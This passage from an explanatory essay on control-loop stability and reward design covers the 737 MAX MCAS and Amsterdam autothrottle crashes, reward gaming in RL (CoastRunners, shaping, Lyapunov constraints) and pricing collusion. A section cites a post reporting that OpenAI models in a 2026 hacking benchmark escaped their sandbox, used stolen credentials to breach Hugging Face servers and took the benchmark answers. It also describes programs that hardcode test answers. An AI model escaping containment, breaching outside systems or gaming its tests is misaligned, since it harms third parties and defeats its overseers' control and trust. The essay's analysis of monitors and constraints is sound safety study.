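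The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) reads the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle passes a threshold while a pilot is flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then has to pull harder on the control column to keep the nose up, which gives the column the required feel. When the angle falls again, MCAS moves the stabiliser back.

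The FAA calls MCAS a "stability-augmentation system", though popular accounts often describe it as a stall-prevention system. FAA tests after the accidents found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules both with and without it. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, Boeing designed the software for high-speed turns and later modified it to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high angles of attack and low speeds. The panel's chair wrote that this change turned a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one, and asked whether poor communication had kept people from noticing the consequences.

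The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft has two. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further, by up to 2.5 degrees in a single command. At 0.27 degrees per second, that took about nine seconds. Each command moved the stabiliser by the full amount, regardless of its position.

Pilots could interrupt MCAS by moving the stabiliser with the electric trim switch on the control wheel. But MCAS reset when the pilot released the switch, and if the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, it issued a new command. If the pilot never touched the switch, MCAS issued one command and stopped. A brief tap could therefore be worse than no correction, because it recovered a fraction of a degree and allowed another command of up to 2.5 degrees.

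### Lion Air 610

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces the first accident to a replacement sensor. An engineer in Denpasar installed it on the left side of the aircraft the day before the crash. The sensor read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and flew on safely to Jakarta, but they did not mention switching it off in their fault report. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training covered MCAS.

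The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610. Its recorder gives the stabiliser's position in units of roughly one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. As soon as the flaps were fully up, the automatic trim ran for about ten seconds and moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The crew extended the flaps again, which disables MCAS, and retracted them nearly three minutes later.

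Over about the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times. Each time the captain trimmed the nose back up, usually for three to seven seconds. The stabiliser was at 6.19 units after his first correction and 4.8 after his last, so each correction fell short of the automatic command by only 0.07 units on average. The captain was keeping the aircraft under control, but he probably had little attention left for finding out what was wrong with it. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading through a checklist for unreliable airspeed and answering air traffic control.

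The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer brought the trim up to 5.4 units, but his later corrections were shorter, lasting one to four seconds. Within 47 seconds the stabiliser went from 5.4 to 0.3 units. By then the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force. The recording ends seven seconds later, with the aircraft descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

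In its first analysis, the FAA was somewhat reassured that the crew of the earlier flight had coped. It concluded that an average crew with no prior awareness of the problem could handle it using existing procedures. The agency ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual, and the MAX kept flying.

### Ethiopian 302

Just over four months later, the left sensor of another MAX failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019), by the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia, records that the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor showed 15.3. The Seattle Times pointed out that a wing would typically risk stalling before 20 degrees. The left reading was therefore absurd, but MCAS continued to use it.

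Investigators disagree about what broke the sensor. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, concluded that the sensor's vane came off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. The final Ethiopian report blamed electrical problems, a finding the NTSB rejected as "unsupported by evidence", according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. MCAS received the same false reading in either case.

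MCAS issued its first command seconds after the autopilot disengaged. The command ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The pilots trimmed back to 2.4. About five seconds later, a second command moved the stabiliser down to 0.4, and the pilots brought it back to 2.3. They then cut power to the trim motor, as the new instructions required. MCAS issued a third command, but the stabiliser did not move.

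This stopped the runaway but left the aircraft badly out of trim. For two and a half minutes both pilots pulled on their columns as the speed rose. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it wasn't working. Half a minute before the end, two brief inputs on the electric trim switches moved the stabiliser from 2.1 to 2.3 units, which means the motor had power again. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS moved the stabiliser to 1.0. The nose dropped, eventually to 40 degrees below the horizon.

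The pilots' share of responsibility is still disputed. The final Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing and held that repeated nose-down commands, triggered by a single faulty sensor, had put the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive. US and French investigators criticised the report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

### Adding up the commands

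Let s(k) be the stabiliser's position before the k-th automatic command, d the size of that command, and p(k) the pilots' correction before the next one. Then

s(k+1) = s(k) − d + p(k).

The recorded positions give the following values. The size of d varies because the pilots sometimes interrupted a command and MCAS makes smaller movements at higher speeds.

| Flight and round | s(k) | d | p(k) | s(k+1) |
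|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, last minute, 1 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Lion Air, 2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Lion Air, 3 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Lion Air, 4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | not recorded | 0.3 |
| Ethiopian, 1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Ethiopian, 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Ethiopian, after power returned | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In the last minute of the Lion Air flight, the automatic commands totalled 5.7 units and the recorded corrections 0.6. The equation has no term that returns s to a resting value, unlike in the reactor, where the gain did this. The trim stays level only if the pilots' corrections cancel the MCAS commands on average. If each correction falls short by 0.5 units, the total shortfall after ten corrections is 5 units.

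### The same loop with a true reading

With a working sensor, the commands would not accumulate like this, because the reading would fall as the nose came down. A toy model shows the difference. Suppose each unit of nose-down trim lowers the true angle of attack α by g degrees, and MCAS issues a command whenever the reading m is above a threshold θ. Let V be the amount by which m exceeds θ, or zero if it doesn't.

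If the sensor works, m = α, and each command lowers V by g·d until V reaches zero and the commands stop. V is therefore a Lyapunov function for the set of states at or below the threshold, and the loop passes the stability test.

If the sensor sticks at 74.5 degrees, as it did on the Ethiopian flight, the commands still lower α, but m no longer changes, so V never falls. The commands continue as long as the pilots keep using the trim switch, and in the toy model s falls without limit. A real stabiliser has mechanical stops that bound its position, but the bound is too loose to save the aircraft.

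A more demanding stability analysis can detect this failure. Treat the frozen reading as an input and ask for input-to-state stability. The reading stays at 74.5 degrees while the trim changes without limit, so a bounded input has an unbounded effect and the model fails. A simulator run with the sensor frozen at a high value would reveal the same runaway. But somebody first has to think of the broken sensor and put it into the model, and the definitions of stability don't prompt anyone to do so. (Hazard analysis, by contrast, begins by asking what could go wrong.)

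The Lion Air sensor failed differently, in a way that is harder to detect. Its reading still rose and fell with the true angle but was 21 degrees too high, so m = α + 21. At one moment the recorder showed 18 degrees from the left sensor and −3 from the right. Since m still responds to the trim, V still falls with every command, but it reaches zero only when the true angle has dropped to θ − 21. If the threshold were 10 degrees, for example, the true angle would have to fall to −11, at which the wings push the aircraft downwards.

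The toy model with the biased sensor converges. If the sensor's error is treated as the input, a bounded error has a bounded effect, as input-to-state stability requires. To notice the problem, an analyst would have to look at the state the loop settles into and know that an airliner must not fly in that state.

A controller regulates its sensor's reading, so it controls the actual quantity only as far as the reading is accurate. MCAS issues the same commands with a sensor that reads 21 degrees too high as it would with a perfect sensor and a threshold 21 degrees too low. Similarly, suppose the chemical reactor's controller has the extra term that accumulates the error, its set-point is 20, and its thermometer reads 4 degrees too high. The controller brings the reading to exactly 20 and holds it there while the reactor sits at 16, which is where it would settle with a perfect thermometer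 and a set-point of 16. The stability proof is the same in both cases, as it was for targets of 20 and 35.

### What the repairs limit and what they check

Boeing's revised software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, checks whether the sensor reading is correct and limits the damage MCAS can do if it isn't.

The main check compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. The readings differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. A test for absurd values would have caught the Ethiopian reading of 74.5 degrees but not the Lion Air reading of 18 degrees, which an aircraft could actually reach.

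Two sensors can show that one of them is wrong but not which one, so the software gives up on both. The aircraft then flies on without the column feel that MCAS exists to provide. The comparison also fails if both sensors are wrong by a similar amount. The FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, which is reasonable for a bird strike, though less so for a repair shop that miscalibrates every sensor it handles. (The manufacturer's repair manual now requires an independent final check for such a bias.)

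The second change limits MCAS to one activation for each episode of high angle of attack, with nose-down commands totalling at most 2.5 degrees. It can no longer activate again during the same episode after the pilots release the trim switch. If this rule alone had applied to the Ethiopian flight, the first command would have moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, and the pilots' two corrections, of 0.3 and 1.9 units, would have brought it back to 4.3. The stabiliser was actually at 2.3 units when they cut power to the trim motor.

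The new activation rule would probably have prevented even the first command. It requires the reading to rise past the threshold after the flaps have come up, but the Ethiopian sensor had been stuck at a high value since shortly after take-off.

Another bound covers repeated activations. The software compares the stabiliser's position with its position when MCAS first activated, and disables MCAS if the difference reaches a set limit. This is close to a barrier function, because it keeps the stabiliser inside a permitted set. The engineers chose a limit at which pilots can still hold level flight with the column alone. To choose it, they had to know what pilots need, because the properties of the trim loop alone don't determine where the limit should be.

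Unlike the sensor comparison, these bounds work even when nobody knows whether the reading is true. They would limit the harm from two sensors that fail together, or from a fault that nobody has thought of. A bounded MCAS with a false reading still pushes the nose down when it shouldn't, but the bound makes the mistake small enough for a pilot to correct.

Boeing also added a monitor that compares the trim commands of the aircraft's two flight control computers and disables a computer whose commands are wrong. For this comparison, the standby computer switches to the same input data as the operating one. The monitor can therefore detect a faulty chip, but if both computers use the same false reading, they will produce the same wrong command and the monitor will not detect the error.

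After the Lion Air accident, the FAA relied on crews to recognise the fault and follow a procedure. It later required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system should not depend on how quickly crews did this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety", because rules can't cover every scenario in a complex system. It recommended designing hazards out where possible instead of counting on pilots to deal with them.

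### Turkish Airlines 1951: a steady controller

The MCAS failure was visible in the stabiliser, which moved further and further from its proper position. In an accident at Amsterdam nine years earlier, the faulty controller's output didn't diverge.

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died and 120 were injured. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to the left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. During the approach it read −8 feet.

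The left altimeter's reading of −8 feet had to be wrong, because the altimeter should show between −2 and −6 feet when all the aircraft's wheels are on the runway. But −8 is within the instrument's working range of −20 to 2,500 feet, and the altimeter's computer labelled the value "normal". The autothrottle, the program that controls engine thrust, used the height from the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the left had flagged a fault.

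The autothrottle has a mode that reduces the engines to idle in the last moments of a landing. It enters this mode when the height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended far enough, and the autothrottle and autopilot are in suitable modes. As the aircraft began its final descent from 2,000 feet, the program's inputs met all these conditions, and the autothrottle moved the thrust levers back to idle. The crew had no immediate reason to be surprised, because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal approach path and it needed to lose both height and speed.

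The autopilot, meanwhile, was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked. With the engines giving almost no thrust, it kept the aircraft on the approach path by raising the nose for more lift as the speed fell. At about 750 feet the speed dropped below the 144 knots the crew had selected. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet, the speed was 107 knots and the stall warning shook the control columns.

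The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over the controls at the same moment, and the still-engaged autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. The crew applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled and was about 350 feet above the ground.

The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the faulty altimeter caused the autothrottle to reduce thrust too soon. It also found that the crew failed to monitor the speed and did not carry out the stall recovery correctly. In laboratory tests, when this type of autothrottle received a false height labelled "normal", it responded "as designed and as intended to function".

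The flight would have satisfied several common stability constraints. The autothrottle's output stayed at its lowest permitted value, so it was bounded and didn't oscillate. The autopilot held the aircraft close to the intended path. The aircraft's mechanical energy fell, like that of the pendulum with friction, because both height and speed decreased during the last minute of the approach. But losing energy too fast is dangerous for an aircraft that still has to reach the runway.

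A constraint on airspeed would have worked. The airspeed sensors gave correct readings throughout, so a rule requiring a safe minimum speed would have detected the problem while there was still time to add power. The Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning, which would apply the same idea without enforcing the limit. As with the motor-driven pendulum, the result depends on which variable is bounded.

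From 2006, Boeing also fitted new aircraft with autothrottle software that checks the two altimeters against each other and allows the landing mode only if they agree to within 20 feet. The software did not run on the older type of autothrottle in about 1,200 aircraft, including the one that crashed. The Board's tests showed that the software could not always prevent the unwanted mode.

There had been plenty of warning before the accident. The aircraft had recorded 148 false radio heights in ten months, but pilots had reported only a few. In 2004 a Boeing safety board discussed two approaches on which the same landing mode had engaged, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because it thought pilots had enough indications to intervene. The FAA reasoned similarly after the Lion Air crash. In both cases the controller was acceptable only as part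 of a larger loop that included a pilot, and the board and the FAA judged that loop safe by assuming that the pilot would respond correctly and in time.

### Sensor faults and wrong goals

All three crashes resulted from a failed sensor and an engineering process that had not properly considered the effects of such a failure, rather than from a badly chosen goal. Boeing, the airlines, the pilots and the passengers all wanted a control column with the right feel and engines that go to idle just before touchdown. The remedies were better comparisons of sensor readings and tighter limits on the controllers, and nobody had to reconsider what MCAS or the autothrottle was for. On this view, the accidents were reliability failures and have little to do with goal-level safety.

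I think that is right about the designers' intentions, but it doesn't settle what the systems were steering towards.

Because its sensor was biased, the Lion Air aircraft's MCAS pushed towards a true angle of attack 21 degrees below the intended threshold. Whether this counts as a wrong goal depends on whether the system includes the sensor. The program alone had the right threshold, but the program and sensor together behaved exactly like a system with the wrong one, and the passengers' safety depended on the two together.

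The point about measurement also applies to goals. Any controller acts on a number, and a proof that the number converges does not show whether it reflects the quantity people care about. It may fail to do so because a vane is broken or because the designer chose a poor measure. In both cases, evidence of the failure has to come from outside the loop, as it did from the second sensor.

Other features of these cases do not carry over to AI goals. The angle of attack is a physical quantity, and a second instrument on the same aircraft was measuring it correctly, so engineers could tell that the left sensor was wrong and by how much. A goal such as pupils' understanding of algebra has no such instrument. Comparing two sensors also helps only against faults that affect one of them. Two exams that reward the same memorised tricks will give similar scores, and both will be wrong about what the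 pupils understand.

Neither MCAS nor the autothrottle caused the false readings, which came from a miscalibrated part, a probable bird strike and an unexplained altimeter fault. By contrast, a program that learns from a score can make the score misleading itself, if it finds actions that raise the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

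## The racing boat that circled for points

In December 2016 the AI company OpenAI described a program that raised its score in this way. The program was trained by *reinforcement learning*. It tried actions, received a number called the reward, and gradually adjusted its *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to collect more reward.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a computer game about a boat race. Most people who play it try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress along the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning programs.

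The program steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than any boat could earn by completing the course normally.

An example with invented numbers shows how circling can earn more points than finishing. Suppose a race lasts 120 seconds, just long enough to complete the course, and finishing earns 100 points. A circuit of the lagoon takes 20 seconds and earns 30 points. Six circuits earn 180 points, so a program that maximises its score will circle. If finishing earned 200 points, the same program should finish the course.

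### Does the boat return to its loop?

While the boat circles, its position stays bounded and its path repeats, but its score grows without bound, rising by 1.5 points a second in the toy example for as long as the race lasts. A stability constraint on the score could have caught the problem if someone had set the limit at the most a boat can earn by completing the course. But to choose that limit, they would have to know that the boat was supposed to complete the course.

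A repeating path is a stable limit cycle only if nearby trajectories return to it. To test this, a tester could save the game in the middle of a circuit, run two copies, and push the boat a few metres sideways in one of them. The saved state would need to include the position and speed of every boat, the time until each target reappears, and any memory the program carries between steps. If the boat returns to the loop after small pushes at many points, the loop is stable. If it drifts away, gets stuck or heads for the finish line, the loop is unstable, at least for pushes of that size.

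OpenAI reports no such test, and nobody else appears to have published one for this boat. But the boat kept circling despite fires and collisions, which suggests it could recover from some disturbances.

Researchers have since run the test on other learned programs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained programs with an internal memory to solve mazes and simple video games. They then perturbed one of two identical copies and measured how the gap δ between them changed. Their indicator is essentially the average of

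log(δ(t+1)/δ(t))

over many steps. It is negative if the copies converge and positive if they separate. For example, if the gap halves during each 20-second circuit, the indicator is −0.035 per second. Over 1,000 steps, it was consistently negative for the trained programs and positive for networks with random weights. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a navigation program, with typical values of −0.004 after training and +0.028 for a random network.

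For the boat, this indicator should use the distance from the pushed copy to the loop, rather than to the other copy. After a push, the boat might rejoin the loop a second late and stay a second late, because each target reappears only some time after the boat hits it. The two copies would then never meet, even though both were following the same loop.

The loops that Li and colleagues found pass through the goal. The program solves the maze, the environment returns it to the start, and it solves the maze again. They suggest that such cycles help explain why these programs cope well with disturbances. A stable loop is therefore a sign of success in their mazes, but in the lagoon it would indicate that the boat will reliably keep missing the finish line. The perturbation test uses only the program's actions and the game's physics. For a given policy, the result would be the same whether finishing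 earned 100 points or 200, just as the reactor's target did not appear in the equation for its error.

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how fast small differences grow when several leading learning algorithms control simulated machines, and found that some of the resulting systems are chaotic. In those systems, a single inaccurate observation can change everything that follows, which is a good reason to test for stability even when the reward is right.

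Stability analysis can also find failures that a score misses. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) examined controllers that were supposed to bring a pendulum to a chosen equilibrium. Computer-assisted proofs confirmed that, under some simple controllers written as formulas, the pendulum could instead follow a periodic orbit that never reached the equilibrium. These orbits incur large penalties, but a controller's average score over many test runs did not reveal whether it had them. Here the analysis could identify the orbits as failures because everyone agreed where the pendulum should come to rest.

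### The bicycle that rode in circles

DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, treats the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward that a designer adds to guide a program towards the final goal. Shaping rewards had led a program to go in circles long before CoastRunners. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward when it headed towards the goal and losing none when it headed away.

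A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a bicycle on a line of four positions with a goal beyond the last. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move forward, a move forward earns a net 2 points and a move back still loses 1. The bicycle therefore gains a point each time it goes forward and back, which it can do indefinitely.

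Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a remedy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and rewards each move from s to s′ by

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which determines how much less a reward counts for each step that it lies in the future. Without discounting, γ = 1. The rewards round a closed loop s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ → s₁ then add up to

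[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(sₙ)] = 0,

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now costs 4, so going forward and back loses 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added any shaping.

The score in CoastRunners cannot have this form. After a full circuit of the lagoon, the boat and the targets are back where they were, so a difference of potentials would be zero, but in the toy example the boat has gained 30 points.

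This condition resembles Lyapunov's, with V = −Φ. A function V that falls at every step also rules out loops, because V would have to be lower when the system returned to a state than when it left. If OpenAI had replaced the points for targets with a potential-based reward, the boat would have had no incentive to circle.

The potential Φ would have determined what the boat did instead. If the change in Φ is the only reward and there is no discounting, the total for a race is Φ(end) − Φ(start), so the best policy is to end the race wherever Φ is highest. If Φ measures progress along the course, the boat heads for the finish line. If Φ measures closeness to the lagoon, the boat goes there and stops, and if Φ is the same everywhere, every route is equally good. So this reward makes the boat race only if someone has already designed Φ to be highest at the finish line.

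A designer might instead keep the original score and add the potential-based reward to it. Ng and colleagues proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is easiest to see in a run that never ends, with γ below one and a bounded potential. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(s(t+1)) − Φ(s(t))] = −Φ(s(0)),

which depends only on the starting state. Like the cross term in the water tank's cost, it cannot favour one policy over another. The theorem protects a correct reward from badly chosen hints, but it protects a faulty reward as well.

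Suppose the toy race always ends in a single final state with potential zero, whether or not the boat has finished. Circling then earns 180 − Φ(start) and finishing earns 100 − Φ(start), so circling is 80 points better whatever potential the designer chooses. If the designer dropped the rule about the final state and set the potential at the finish line 90 points higher than in the lagoon, finishing would win by 10 points, but the extra 90 points would be a larger prize for finishing.

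A well-chosen potential could even make matters worse. Klassen notes that one way to speed up learning is to choose a potential close to the value function, the most reward the program can expect to collect from each state. Under the faulty score, that potential would be high near the lagoon, so it would help the boat find the lagoon sooner.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward that isn't potential-based can change the optimal policy in some environments. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal policy. To repair a faulty reward, a designer therefore has to make a change that the theorem doesn't cover, which requires knowing what the program should do.

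### Learning under a Lyapunov constraint

Other methods leave the reward unchanged and restrict the policies a program may use. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) start with a goal state chosen by the designer, a Lyapunov function v with its minimum there, and an initial policy that works close to the goal. The program learns a statistical model of the system, including how uncertain each prediction is. It accepts a policy for a region only if v falls at every step even under the model's pessimistic predictions. As it collects more data, the uncertainty shrinks and the region can grow.

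If the system is smooth enough and the estimates of uncertainty are reliable, then with high probability every trajectory that starts in the region stays there and converges to the goal. In simulation, the method improved a neural network that balanced an inverted pendulum, without the pendulum ever falling over during training. (To speed up learning, Berkenkamp and colleagues used narrower error margins in this experiment, so the high probability applied to each state separately rather than to the whole region at once.)

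If the finish line had been the goal state, this method would have ruled out the lagoon loop, because v cannot fall at every step and also return to an earlier value. But the designer would have had to tell the program where the finish line was, which the score left out. The method would also have been hard to apply, because it checks v on a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A pendulum has two state variables, and a race with several boats and reappearing targets has many more.

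The designer also has to decide how to choose v. In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues set v(x) to the total cost still to come, so it falls at each step by the cost of that step. This is convenient, but the certificate then depends on the costs being right, much as the reactor's controller reflected whatever cost function its designer had minimised. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) also links stability to cost. If the Lyapunov function is the cost itself, the paper's method for finding a stabilising policy makes the same updates, apart from a scale factor, as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for reducing cost.

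Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, constrain something else. Their program pursues its ordinary objective, but each state x also has a separate safety cost d(x), and the expected total of these costs must not exceed a limit d₀. They use a non-negative function L that satisfies

L(x) ≥ d(x) + E[L(x′)] and L(x₀) ≤ d₀,

where x₀ is the starting state, x′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. One can think of L as the remaining safety budget, which must fall on average by at least the cost of each step. Adding up the steps shows that the expected total cost is at most d₀. If the program starts with a policy that respects the limit, exact versions of the method keep every later policy within it too.

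Chow and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated robot that had to cross a grid quickly while driving over only a limited number of obstacles. The versions with neural networks have no exact guarantee, but once they had found a policy that respected the limit, all their later policies did too. A common alternative, which subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, was more likely to exceed the limit during training.

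An obvious way to measure safety for the boat is to count collisions. Suppose that circling for a whole race causes three collisions, finishing causes none, and the limit is an average of one collision per race. The highest-scoring policy within that limit is to circle in a third of races and finish the rest, which averages one collision and (180 + 100 + 100)/3 ≈ 127 points per race. The constraint reduces both collisions and circling by two thirds, even though nobody has noticed that the score is faulty. A limit of zero would end the circling, but if the program learned to circle without hitting anything, no limit on collisions would stop it.

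Later research divides the work between the designer and the constraint in the same way. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines safety as never entering a given set of unsafe states. Its open problems include whether certificates remain valid when neural networks only approximate the relevant functions, or when conditions differ from those in training. *LC-SAC* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) applies a Lyapunov constraint to simulated drones and to a cart that balances a pole. The designer supplies a reference position or path, and the constraint penalises the program when a Lyapunov function of the distance from that reference rises in a learned model of the system.

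The constraint made some training more reliable. On the pole-balancing task, the unconstrained algorithm averaged 106 points with a standard deviation of 52, because some training runs collapsed. A variant that penalised average violations scored 132 with a standard deviation of 1. In the main version, which focused on the worst violations, one run still collapsed. When the drones had to follow a moving reference, the constraint reduced the reward by 4 to 15 per cent.

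Kushwaha and Biron also tried using the same Lyapunov function as a shaping potential. By the invariance theorem, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the reward fell by 77 per cent when a drone had to follow a path in two dimensions, and by more than 90 per cent in three. The shaping term had grown large enough to outweigh the reward for the task. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a program will find an optimal policy.

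As used in the experiments, Kushwaha and Biron's constraint requires only that the Lyapunov function V not rise. They write that this implies asymptotic stability, but a frictionless pendulum meets the same requirement and never stops swinging. If V were the squared distance to a buoy at the finish, a boat could circle the buoy at a constant distance forever without violating the constraint. To exclude such loops, the constraint would have to require V to fall strictly.

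### Reward gaming in recent models

Each of these constraints needs a designer who can write down where the boat should go or what it should avoid. OpenAI suggested that a program could instead learn this by imitating human players, by having people evaluate the boat's behaviour, or by inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It warned that the last method could also go wrong if, for example, a program learned from video games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty and assumed the same where much more was at stake. Even a correct reward may not be enough, because a program can learn the wrong goal from it.

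Much more capable systems still show this problem, called *reward gaming* or reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of two of its models in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests for this test.

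The models used substantial computation to look for a way out of their isolated test environment. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected the environment to outside package registries, and exploited it to gain unrestricted internet access. They then used stolen credentials and several more vulnerabilities to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed the benchmark's solutions in its database.

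A test for limit cycles would have found nothing here, because the models' actions formed a single path rather than a loop. A convergence test would not have flagged a problem either, because the models overcame one obstacle after another and reached the solutions, as an honest attempt should also do.

A constraint on where the models could go would have revealed the problem, because the models left the isolated environment that was meant to be the permitted set. A monitor for unexpected internet connections could detect this without any information about the models' goals. Preventing it would have been harder, because a proof that the models would stay inside would have needed an accurate description of the connecting software, which had a flaw nobody knew about.

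If the solutions had been inside the environment, the models could have copied them without crossing any boundary. A model can also game the reward in a programming task while staying within bounds, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. The program's output would be bounded, and it would use only permitted files and pass the same tests every time.

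Researchers could measure how often stability tests miss such cases. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, built to study when models learn to cheat and whether monitoring can detect it. With labelled examples of honest and cheating solutions, researchers could estimate how often each kind passes a given stability test, then use those two rates to calculate the likelihood ratio from the first section.

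The results would probably depend on the models. EleutherAI, a research group, found it harder than expected to make models cheat through reinforcement learning, and suspected that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. When it trained models directly on examples instead, GPT-OSS models carried cheating over much more readily.

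## Pricing programs that settled on high prices

Pricing programs may earn their owners exactly the profit the owners wanted, at the customers' expense. This differs from the case of the boat that circled in a lagoon, which OpenAI did not want. It is still a failure of goal-level safety, which covers the people a system affects as well as its owners. Because the harm arises from how several programs respond to one another, inspecting any one of them may not reveal it.

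### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period both firms set a price at the same moment. With A = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) and B = exp((2 − p₂)/0.25), the first firm sells

q₁ = A/(A + B + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1)·q₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither product.

The *competitive price* is 1.47. If both firms charge it, each earns a profit of 0.223, and neither can earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. If one owner controlled both firms, it would charge the *monopoly price* of 1.92, and each firm would earn 0.337. But each firm has a reason to undercut the monopoly price, because cutting its price to 1.66 while the other still charges 1.92 raises its own profit to 0.41 and reduces the other's to 0.20.

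Cartels deal with this temptation by threatening to retaliate. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements between firms, so regulators worry that pricing programs could reach cartel prices without one.

### Two programs that learned to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two learning programs set prices in this market. The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. For every pair of prices from the previous period, and every price the program could charge next, the table holds an estimate of future profit. With 15 possible prices it has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates one of them:

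Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[profit + δ·max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s is the previous pair of prices, a is the price the program just charged, s′ is the new pair, and the maximum is over the prices a′ it could charge next. The learning rate α sets how fast new results replace old ones, and δ = 0.95 is the discount factor. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and these random choices become rarer over time. The two programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

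Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the *profit gain*

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the profit at the competitive price and π_M the profit at the monopoly price. So Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. It lay between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. In the combination that they examined most closely, it averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions, or a profit of about 0.32 per firm. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

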